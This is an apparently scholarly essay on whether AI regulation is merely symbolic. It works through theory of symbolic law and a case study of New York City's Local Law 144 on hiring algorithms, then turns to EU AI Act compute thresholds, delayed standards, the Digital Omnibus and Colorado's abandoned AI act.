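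McConnell's main example is Britain's appointment of a "Drugs Tsar" in 1998, which gave the public someone visibly in charge of a problem that no single official could have solved. Legislators who want to prevent suicides linked to chatbots may also face a problem they can't solve, since even psychiatrists are poor at predicting which patients will attempt suicide.

Legislatures and regulators can make a law empty, but so can the companies it applies to, after it has passed. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, examines how American employers responded to civil-rights law. The law banned discrimination without saying precisely what employers had to do, and enforcement was weak. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies and set up special offices and complaints procedures. These measures showed that the employer took the law seriously, whether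 or not they changed who got hired or promoted. Personnel managers and lawyers then spread the measures from company to company as the proper way to comply.

Judges later also began to accept these policies and procedures. In a 2011 study of federal decisions from 1965 to 1999, Lauren Edelman and colleagues found that courts increasingly treated them as evidence of fair treatment without checking whether they worked. Since 1998, an American employer has been able to defend itself against some claims of harassment by a supervisor by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaints procedure. Procedures that companies designed for themselves thus came to help define what the law required. The same could happen with AI if regulators come to accept whatever risk assessments companies already produce.

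Such paperwork sometimes reflects real improvement. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies that promised to police themselves actually improved. The study covered American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Companies were more likely to keep the promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely if they already had a poor record.

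### Intent and effect

People who call a law symbolic may mean either that legislators never expected it to work or that it didn't work. Lin's *Fig Leaves, Pipe Dreams, and Myopia* distinguishes "fig leaves", which appear to address a problem without necessarily solving it, from "pipe dreams", which legislators adopt in good faith but which can't succeed. Either kind of law can leave children who use chatbots no safer.

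A law can also turn out stronger than its authors expected. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act of 1973 almost without opposition, and according to the legal historian Shannon Petersen, many legislators thought of it as a largely symbolic measure to protect animals like bald eagles and grizzly bears. Five years later the Supreme Court used it to stop a nearly finished dam in Tennessee for the sake of the snail darter, a small fish. (Congress then passed an exemption for the dam.)

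Evidence of symbolic intent has to come from how people made the law. It might include a private admission, an amendment that removed the penalties but kept the title, or a refusal to fund the agency responsible. Weak wording is not enough by itself, because a legislator may accept a weak bill as the best one that can pass. A wish for publicity isn't enough either, since politicians also seek credit for laws that work.

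Showing that a law had a symbolic effect requires evidence that it hardly changed companies' conduct and that it reassured people. Evidence about conduct comes from comparing what companies did before and after the law, or comparing them with similar companies elsewhere. Evidence of reassurance comes from polls, complaints or news coverage from before and after the law. Critics of AI laws usually offer some evidence that conduct hardly changed, but very little that people were reassured.

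### Laws that only look symbolic

The word "symbolic" often gets attached to laws that have some other fault, or no fault at all.

Some laws have an expressive effect, which means they change what people do by changing what people think is right or normal, even if nobody enforces the penalty. Such a law works through symbols, but it isn't symbolic in the sense used here, because it changes conduct.

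A legislature may pass a weak law as a first step, learn from it and strengthen it. Ahlers sees the American air-pollution Act of 1970 as the result of fifteen years of gradual lawmaking, and disputes historians' frequent description of the earlier laws as weak and ineffectual. In 1990 Congress replaced the failed programme on hazardous pollutants with a list of 189 substances and told the EPA to base its standards on the best control technology that plants could achieve. Wichers and colleagues doubted at the time that this would work better. Nobody can tell in a weak law's first year whether it is a first step, and a promise to strengthen it later is not evidence that it constrains anyone now.

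A law or regulator is **captured** when it comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Murray Edelman conflated capture with symbolism, because a quiet public makes capture easier. But a captured law may have large practical effects. A licence that only the biggest AI companies could afford would greatly change the market by keeping out their competitors. Someone who suspects capture should ask who gained from the law, as well as whether anything changed.

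A law can change behaviour and still miss its target. Griffiths distinguishes a rule's direct effects, which are the changes in behaviour it causes, from its indirect effects, which are the social consequences of those changes. If a rule says to drive on the right, the direct effect is that people do so, and the indirect effect is fewer crashes. Techdirt predicts that SB 243 will make chatbots recite crisis-line numbers at any hint of distress, which would be a strong direct effect with a bad or useless indirect one. Griffiths also counts avoidance as a direct effect, which would include withdrawing a chatbot from a state to escape a rule.

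### Five tests

Changes in conduct are hard to observe, especially when a law is new. But one can usually find out whether a law is capable of constraining a company:

1. **Does the rule require a change in conduct?** A rule that describes what companies already do requires nothing of them, though it may stop them from getting worse.
2. **Can anyone outside the company see a breach?** A customer can see a missing warning on a screen, but not a safety test that the company never ran.
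3. **Does someone have the power and the staff to enforce it?** An agency may have wide powers on paper and nobody to use them. Private lawsuits can partly make up for this.
4. **Does the expected penalty exceed the gain from breaking the rule?**
5. **Is the rule in force?** A court order, a delay or a repeal can stop a rule before it applies to anyone.

The fourth test comes from the economics of crime, which the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968. A company that cares only about money will obey if

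*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that the company is caught and made to pay, *F* is the fine, and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

The way a statute counts violations can matter much more than the fine it names. Suppose complying would cost a company $200,000 and the fine is $25,000. Even a company that was certain to be caught would save $175,000 by breaking the rule. But if the regulator can impose the fine separately for each of 1,000 affected users, the total is $25 million, and the expected fine exceeds the cost of complying once *p*, the chance of being caught, is above 0.8%.

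The chance of paying is usually a good deal lower than the chance that someone notices. If a regulator learns of one breach in five, takes action on a quarter of those and wins 80% of its cases, then

*p* = 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.04.

At 4%, the expected penalty is $1 million in the case with 1,000 users and only $1,000 in the case with a single fine.

In this formula, *F* should also include damages, legal costs, lost customers and any order to withdraw the product, which may cost an AI company far more than the fine. Outsiders rarely know *G*. Many companies also obey laws without making this calculation, because their lawyers tell them to or their managers think they should.

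The tests overlap, since a breach that nobody can see has a *p* close to zero. A law can fail one of them and still have an effect, because companies sometimes prepare for a rule before it applies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* advises policymakers to use the "signaling power" of regulation that companies expect. Passing all five tests doesn't guarantee results either. Good evidence of what companies actually did should count for more than the tests, which also don't measure whether the public feels reassured.

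### Can a symbol change conduct by itself?

The main objection to this approach is that it gives too much weight to penalties. In *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that laws can change behaviour by changing social norms. His examples include rules about littering and cleaning up after dogs. The police rarely enforce these rules, so they would count as empty under the fourth test, but many people obey them, and a dog owner who doesn't may get angry looks from strangers.

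There is good evidence that a law can change behaviour even when the penalty for breaking it is tiny. Some Swiss cantons used to have compulsory voting with a fine of about one franc, too little to influence anyone who considered only the cost. The economist Patricia Funk found in 2007 that turnout fell significantly when cantons abolished the duty to vote.

A small fine can also increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. In an experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, several Israeli day-care centres introduced a modest fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw lateness as something they could pay for. The number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

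Schwitters (2016), in *How Law Matters*, argues that a law can work without much official enforcement if the rule is clear and precise, so that people know what others expect of them. Lukewarm acceptance is enough. It also helps if other citizens enforce the rule informally. Griffiths gives the example of a passenger on a Dutch train who wants to work and points to the "silence" sign. The others usually stop talking, and if they don't, threatening to call the conductor has always been enough. Schwitters likewise argues that persuasion and coercion often work together, and that a legislature's arguments carry extra weight partly because the state can enforce its laws.

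These conditions hold for some AI rules but not others. Anyone can check whether a chatbot tells its users that it is a machine. The rule is precise and cheap to follow, and a company that ignored it would look bad to customers and journalists, so most companies might well comply even if the fine were tiny. But outsiders can't see how thoroughly a company tests a model before release. They can't criticize it for skipping a test they don't know about, and skipping the test might save months in a race with competitors. The company's own engineers would know, and some of them might object or tell a regulator, but they would be risking their jobs.

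Sunstein's objection is therefore a good reason not to call a law symbolic just because its fines are small. But anyone who defends a law by its expressive effect is still claiming that it changes conduct, and has to show that it did. Sunstein himself thought that people should judge expressive laws largely by their consequences. Schwitters, citing Sunstein, notes that some people support a law mainly to show where they stand, and that evidence about whether it works is unlikely to change their minds.

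## A test case: New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Local Law 144 is a good test of premise 4, the claim that AI rules don't change what firms do. New York City has been able to enforce it since July 2023, and several groups of researchers have checked what employers did. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) traces the law to longstanding efforts to make the city government's own algorithms more transparent. City politicians redirected those efforts towards commercial software in 2020, so the law didn't come from a sudden panic. The City Council passed it in November 2021, and the mayor neither signed nor vetoed it.

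### What employers must do

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, ranks or classifies people who apply for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool, and what the tool assesses, at least ten business days before using it. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as disability law, gives the applicant a right to one.

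The audit compares how often the tool favours people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. Its main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 40% / 50% = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though such a ratio doesn't prove illegal discrimination.

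Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, includes in its rules a made-up audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144. The department confirms in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law "does not require any specific actions" after a bad result. Other laws still forbid discrimination, but a different city agency handles those complaints.

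The idea was that publicity would let applicants avoid employers with biased tools, which would give employers a reason to buy fairer ones.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

The statute applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The department's rules of April 2023 define this phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

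Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring CVs. The first weights the score at 40%, and experience and education at 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second weights experience at 40%, and the score and education at 30% each, so it doesn't. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and applicants can't see the weights.

Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research by Lara Groves and colleagues, who found that industry lobbying influenced the definition. That fits Murray Edelman's argument that the public gets a statute while organised groups win favourable details in it.

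### Looking for the audits

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents as a job-seeker might. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers that had openings in the city at the time, the students found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

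These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have paid for an audit and hidden it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider finds no evidence of compliance but can't conclude that anyone has broken the law, because they don't know whether the law applies. Consumer Reports emailed the employers for the study, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

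The study has other limits. Most of the employers in it hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses and restaurants, for example. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

Gerchick and colleagues did a longer search, in which a team of six spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, while over 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the city's definition, and some of these companies may not hire in New York, so the gap doesn't measure how many companies broke the law. The law requires a new audit every year, but the team found 2024 successors for only 13 of the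 25 reports from 2023.

### What the published audits show

The published results look fairly good when each ratio is counted separately. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios, of which nine were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These findings can both be true because the first is a count of ratios and the second is a share of audits. The 386 ratios came from just 13 distinct reports, so the nine low ones could be spread across most of the reports.

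There is some evidence that employers published the better results. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, if not most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the students began their search. Wright and colleagues can't prove from their data that employers hid bad audits, but the data are what one would expect if they did.

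Even an honest audit can be misleading if applicants' data is incomplete. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In the earlier example, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advanced, so the women's impact ratio was 0.8. Suppose another 50 applicants, whose sex wasn't recorded, were all women. If none of them advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 27%, and their impact ratio would be 0.53. If all of them advanced, the rate would be 90/150, or 60%, higher than the men's.

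Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave the number of unknown applicants. Under the extreme assumption that all of them belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that they had the same mix of sex and race as the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

Combining data can also hide bias. The city lets auditors pool applicants across jobs and even across employers. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for another. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.6, but in the pooled data 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women advance, which gives a ratio of 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) notes that the city's guidance doesn't address the difference between pooled ratios and ratios for each job.

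Auditors may also use "test data" when there are too few real applicants. The department set no standards for such data, and Gerchick and colleagues found an audit that used randomly generated scores, which can't show whether the tool is biased.

### How the city enforced the law

The department relied mainly on complaints and received hardly any. In 2024 a spokesperson told the Columbia News Service that the city had received none (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*). *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that it received "very few" from July 2023 to June 2025. The shortage of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying, because the department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which applicants could hardly know if the employer never told them it was using one.

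Complaining was also difficult in practice. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the department had enforced the law. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, and 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.)

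The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, including doubts about auditors' independence and about the data. The department had drawn its 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the comparison shows how badly it checked companies that had done something to comply. It doesn't cover companies that had published no audit.

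The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it mostly waits for complaints, and its helpline usually misdirects them, so it wouldn't see much evidence either way.

### What an employer risks by hiding an audit

Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for breaking the law at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 a day for 365 days. Suppose an employer uses a covered tool all year without publishing an audit, and there is a 2% chance that the city catches it and collects the maximum. The expected penalty is

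0.02 × $547,500 = $10,950 a year.

Even 2% may be too high for the law's first two years. When Gerchick and colleagues finished their paper in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action.

Now suppose the employer has an audit with several ratios below 0.8. Publishing it would give evidence to regulators and to rejected applicants, who can sue under older discrimination law, as in *Mobley v. Workday*. If publication raises the yearly chance of a claim by *q*, and a claim costs *L*, then hiding the audit is cheaper when

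*q* × *L* > $10,950.

In 2023 the company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. For a claim of that size, hiding the audit is cheaper than publishing it if publication raises the chance of a claim by more than 3 percentage points. For a $5 million claim, the threshold is about 0.2 points.

If publishing an audit adds 2 percentage points to an employer's chance of facing a $5 million claim, the expected cost of publishing is $100,000. For hiding audits to cost more than that on average, the city would have to catch and fully penalise more than 18% of the employers that hide them.

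That figure depends heavily on how the city counts violations. The statute treats each failure to notify an applicant as a separate violation, and the law firm Fisher Phillips points out that total penalties have no cap. An employer that also failed to notify 1,000 applicants could owe roughly another $1.5 million, and the chance of a penalty needed to make honesty the less expensive choice would fall to about 5%. An employer that wants to hide an audit has a reason to skip the notices, because they would reveal that it uses a covered tool.

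Many employers can avoid the law's requirements without breaking it by giving the tool's score slightly less weight than some other criterion. Their use of the tool then falls outside the law's definition, so they have no obligations under it, however strictly the city enforces it.

Legislators could change these incentives with a safe harbour, a provision that would protect employers from some liability if they published an honest audit. But it might also protect employers that had discriminated. Connecticut has taken a different approach in a law that borrows from New York's and takes effect in October 2027. According to Cunningham and Witt, it requires detailed notices but no audits, and lets courts consider an employer's bias testing when they decide discrimination claims. That gives employers a reason to test their tools, but not to publish the results.

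### The five tests

Local Law 144 is in force, but it does poorly on the other tests of whether a law can constrain a company. It creates new duties to audit, publish and notify, but none of them requires an employer to change a biased tool. Outsiders can spot a sloppy audit, but they usually can't tell whether an employer that hasn't published one is breaking the law. Unless the city catches far more employers or fines them for every missing notice, an employer with a bad audit may well save money by hiding it.

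Sources disagree about whether the department that enforces the law can investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues say it can't. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's staff concluded that it can but rarely does. The statute supports the Comptroller's staff, because it lets the city's lawyers bring "any action or proceeding that may be appropriate" without requiring a complaint. So the main problem seems to have been a lack of staff and effort. The department itself blamed a lack of resources.

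It's harder to establish whether the law reassured anyone. Gerchick and colleagues quote a 2023 news report saying that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law has never required. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, told the Columbia News Service that "it looks like we're regulating AI" even though few companies comply. Both suggest how the law could create a false impression, but they aren't evidence that job-seekers felt safer.

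### Employers that changed anyway

Some employers apparently stopped using the tools before the city had penalised anyone, which is the best evidence against calling the law empty. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told the Columbia News Service that some employers had given up AI in hiring because of the law. One company that replied to Consumer Reports said that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. These reports show that a law with almost no enforcement can still change what cautious companies do, but nobody has counted how many employers responded this way.

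The law also led some companies to disclose more. All 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected refer to Local Law 144, so the law probably prompted most of them. Some came from the vendors that make the tools, even though the law requires employers, not vendors, to have the tools audited. Premise 4 is therefore too strong if it means that the law changed nothing.

No one knows whether these changes reduced discrimination. Some of Schulman's clients had hoped AI would help them find more diverse candidates, and worried about going back to alumni networks and word of mouth. Human recruiters can be biased too, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

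The city's enforcement may also improve. The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use the city's technical experts. But these changes leave null compliance largely untouched, because the department declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, and it wouldn't commit to fully investigating the potential problems the Comptroller's staff had found.

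Since then the department has gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools in case the department contacts them. The City Council has ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, under *Local Law 25 of 2026*. More inspectors could find more employers that break the law, but the department can't penalise an employer whose tool falls outside its own definition.

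## Why AI rules arrive late and go out of date

The definition in New York City's hiring law was narrow from the start. A definition can also be sensible at first and later stop fitting the technology. According to Premise 3, this happens because AI changes quickly.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Technology tends to change faster than the law written for it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. The American law professor Gary Marchant argues that the gap is widening because technologies develop ever faster while legislatures deadlock and agencies take longer to make rules. This leaves some technologies under outdated rules and others under none. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the Technology Liberation Front, calls the problem "the great equalizer" because it forces governments of every kind to rethink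 how they regulate.

Acting sooner has its own problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is usually easy to change before people know what harm it will do, but slow and expensive to change by the time they find out. Collingridge's example was an early British Royal Commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

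A technology gets harder to control partly because people arrange their lives and businesses around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that groups then form with an interest in keeping it. An employer that has laid off most of its recruiters because software now sorts the CVs will probably fight a rule against the software.

Collingridge's dilemma is a tendency that governments sometimes overcome. They removed lead from petrol, although it took them decades. The dilemma applies to some AI systems more than others. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change the chatbot's behaviour for every user overnight, however popular it is. But if the company has published the model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies.

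### How new technology breaks a rule

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, looks at legal problems that followed technologies from railways to in vitro fertilisation (IVF). She is wary of the popular image of a race between law and technology, because neither is a single thing with a measurable speed. Most inventions, such as the electric can opener, raise no new legal problems. Such problems tend to arise when a technology lets people do something they couldn't do before.

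She identifies four kinds of legal problem. People may want a special law to ban, restrict or encourage the new activity. Existing rules may be unclear, as when lawyers had to ask whether software was "tangible" property for sales tax purposes. A rule may cover things it shouldn't or fail to cover things it should. A rule may also rest on an assumption that is no longer true.

Statutes written for AI have run into more specific versions of these problems. The technology a statute targets may change, or the number it uses to identify risky models may stop tracking the risk. A statute may also depend on technical standards that nobody has written by the time it is due to apply. Bennett Moses's list rightly omits missing standards, since they can delay a law even if the technology doesn't change.

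### A law proposed before ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. Software for ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers would be high-risk and face detailed requirements, while a spam filter would face almost none.

This works badly for a general-purpose model, which other companies can build into a chatbot, a hiring tool or a medical device. The model's maker may know nothing about the hiring tool, and the tool's seller may know little about the model's training. According to the European Parliament's timeline, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a separate chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The final text appeared in July 2024.

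Slow lawmaking has drawbacks, but here it gave legislators time to respond when the technology changed. If the EU had passed the Act within a year, the Act would have had no chapter on the models that soon caused most of the public concern.

### When a number stops tracking risk

The new chapter puts extra safety duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk". To identify these models, legislators chose a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of calculations used in training. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶, ten times as many.

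For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each a little shorter than a word on average. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

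That puts it over the EU's threshold but under the two American ones.

Compute has advantages as a trigger for regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that there are accepted ways to measure it, that a company can estimate it before training starts, and that data centre operators may be able to check it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues that governments should be able to pause dangerous training, defends compute as a pragmatic but indirect proxy for risk.

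But the link between compute and ability keeps changing. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵. V3 matched or beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests with less than a sixth of the training compute.

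If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, a model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 could be matched by one below the 10²⁵ threshold about eight months later. The California report warns that legislators may have to update thresholds very often for this reason.

A model can also become more capable after its main training. A company can let it work through a problem at length before answering, or try many solutions and pick the best. This takes a lot of computation, but none of it counts towards a training threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says the extra training that prepares a model to work this way can take very little computation, and cites an estimate that using models takes about four times as much computation as training them. Companies can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation,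 so that the small model gains much of the large one's ability while staying under the threshold.

Meanwhile, companies spend more on training every year, so a fixed threshold catches more models. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ by about mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. The threshold will therefore catch many large models that are ordinary by then and miss some exceptional small ones.

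Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is over the EU's training compute threshold. Epoch AI marks many of its estimates as speculative, and couldn't rule out that another 22 models were over the threshold. Where companies publish too little for a direct calculation, it estimates compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that Epoch AI puts at 1.5 × 10²⁵ could easily be below the threshold.

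Compute thresholds still have some use. A company training an unusually large model is more likely to produce something nobody has seen before, and regulators need some way to find it before release. The threshold in the AI Act is also only a presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. The California report advises using compute alongside other measures. The alternatives it considers most promising are test results and evidence of a model's effects once people are using it, though both have practical problems, most obviously that they come after the company has trained the model.

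### Waiting for standards

The AI Act states its duties for high-risk systems in general terms, such as requiring an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to turn these phrases into technical specifications. A company that follows one of these "harmonised standards" is presumed to have met the corresponding duty.

According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and wanted them by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, and they missed that too. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request, while the others were still unfinished.

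For general-purpose models, the Commission hadn't even asked for standards by then. It refers companies to a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't give them the same presumption.

Missing standards don't legally prevent a company from obeying the Act, but the company must work out for itself what "appropriate" means, and may have to redo the work if a regulator disagrees. Many member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules, so companies there had no regulator to ask.

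### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems, which led to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble attributes the delay to standards and national authorities not being in place on time, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The first postponement is sixteen months, though Raposo gives it as seventeen.

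The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties it postponed would have started to apply. Sources disagree about when the EU adopted it. The timeline from the European Parliament's research service gives 29 May, which can't be right because the text of Parliament's formal vote, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), is dated 16 June. The Council adopted it on 29 June. EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, gives the date of signature as 8 July, the date used in the regulation's full title.

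The postponement also increases the number of products that may escape the duties for longer. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A company could therefore avoid the requirements by launching early and leaving the design alone. That would be awkward for most AI products, which companies revise all the time, but it might suit the seller of a simple scoring tool.

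Besides delaying rules, the regulation softened a duty that already applied. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough and must only take measures to support their learning. The regulation also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. Companies had to comply from 2 December 2026, just over four months after the regulation appeared.

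### Colorado's act that never applied

Colorado enacted its first AI act, SB 24-205, but scrapped it before it took effect. The act covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about things like jobs, loans, housing and health care. Companies that made or used such a system would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by it. Companies that used one would also have had to tell people about the system and assess its likely effects.

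Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session. At a special session that August, they postponed the start to the end of June 2026 after more negotiations with technology companies, business groups and consumer advocates broke down. In May 2026 they replaced the act with the narrower SB 26-189.

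New technology had little to do with this. Employers and banks were using software to rank people well before 2024, and the objections to the act were mostly about its cost, breadth and legal risk for companies. People in Colorado could read in 2024 that their state had passed a pioneering law against AI discrimination, but two and a half years later no company had been required to obey it.

A long wait before a law applies also favours the organised groups that Murray Edelman described. These groups usually press their case at a regulator's hearings, but in Colorado they could do so in the legislature before the law applied.

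### How much AI changes during the wait

One can roughly compare these delays with the speed of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 METR estimated that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every four months in its most recent data. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, it doubles *L* / *D* times while a law that takes *L* months is being made.

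| Period | Months | Doublings at 7 months each | Doublings at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: proposal to original date for high-risk systems (August 2026) | 63 | 9 | 16 |
| AI Act: proposal to new date for stand-alone high-risk systems (December 2027) | 79 | 11 | 20 |
| AI Act: proposal to new date for AI in regulated products (August 2028) | 87 | 12 | 22 |
| The sixteen-month postponement alone | 16 | 2 | 4 |
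| Colorado: first act signed to start of its replacement (January 2027) | 32 | 5 | 8 |

Twenty doublings would multiply the time horizon by about a million, and eleven by about two thousand. The results for the long periods in the table therefore depend heavily on the doubling time, and four months is certainly too fast for 2021. The figures for the postponement of the high-risk duties are more useful because that period is short and recent. During the postponement, the length of the tasks models can handle would grow sixteenfold if it doubled every four months, and about fivefold if it doubled every seven.

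These figures also depend on the quality of the measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster pace, which is short compared with a delay of several years.

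A more serious objection is that the tests may not resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with OpenAI's figures on how its own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long. That is about five doublings, so if task length doubled every four months, real work would trail the benchmarks by about twenty months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would mean that task length in real work takes more than four months to double. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also conclude that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

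Even a perfect measurement would show only how much AI had improved, and improvement doesn't necessarily make a rule obsolete. A rule that exempts small models from safety tests could be out of date after two doublings, but a duty to tell applicants that software will rank them makes as much sense after twenty. So the table is most useful for assessing rules that depend on what a model can do, and of very little use for rules on how companies treat the people their software judges.

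### How much of the delay technology explains

The standards for high-risk systems would probably have been late even if AI had stopped improving in 2023. They cover uses such as ranking applicants and scoring borrowers, which were already familiar when the Commission made its proposal. Agreeing on how to test such systems is hard, and new kinds of model may have made it harder. But standards bodies work by consensus and are often slow even with much older technologies.

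Cost was another reason for the postponement. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the Omnibus as part of a wider campaign to make the EU more competitive by cutting burdens on business. The campaign drew on a report in which Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, argued that excessive regulation holds European companies back.

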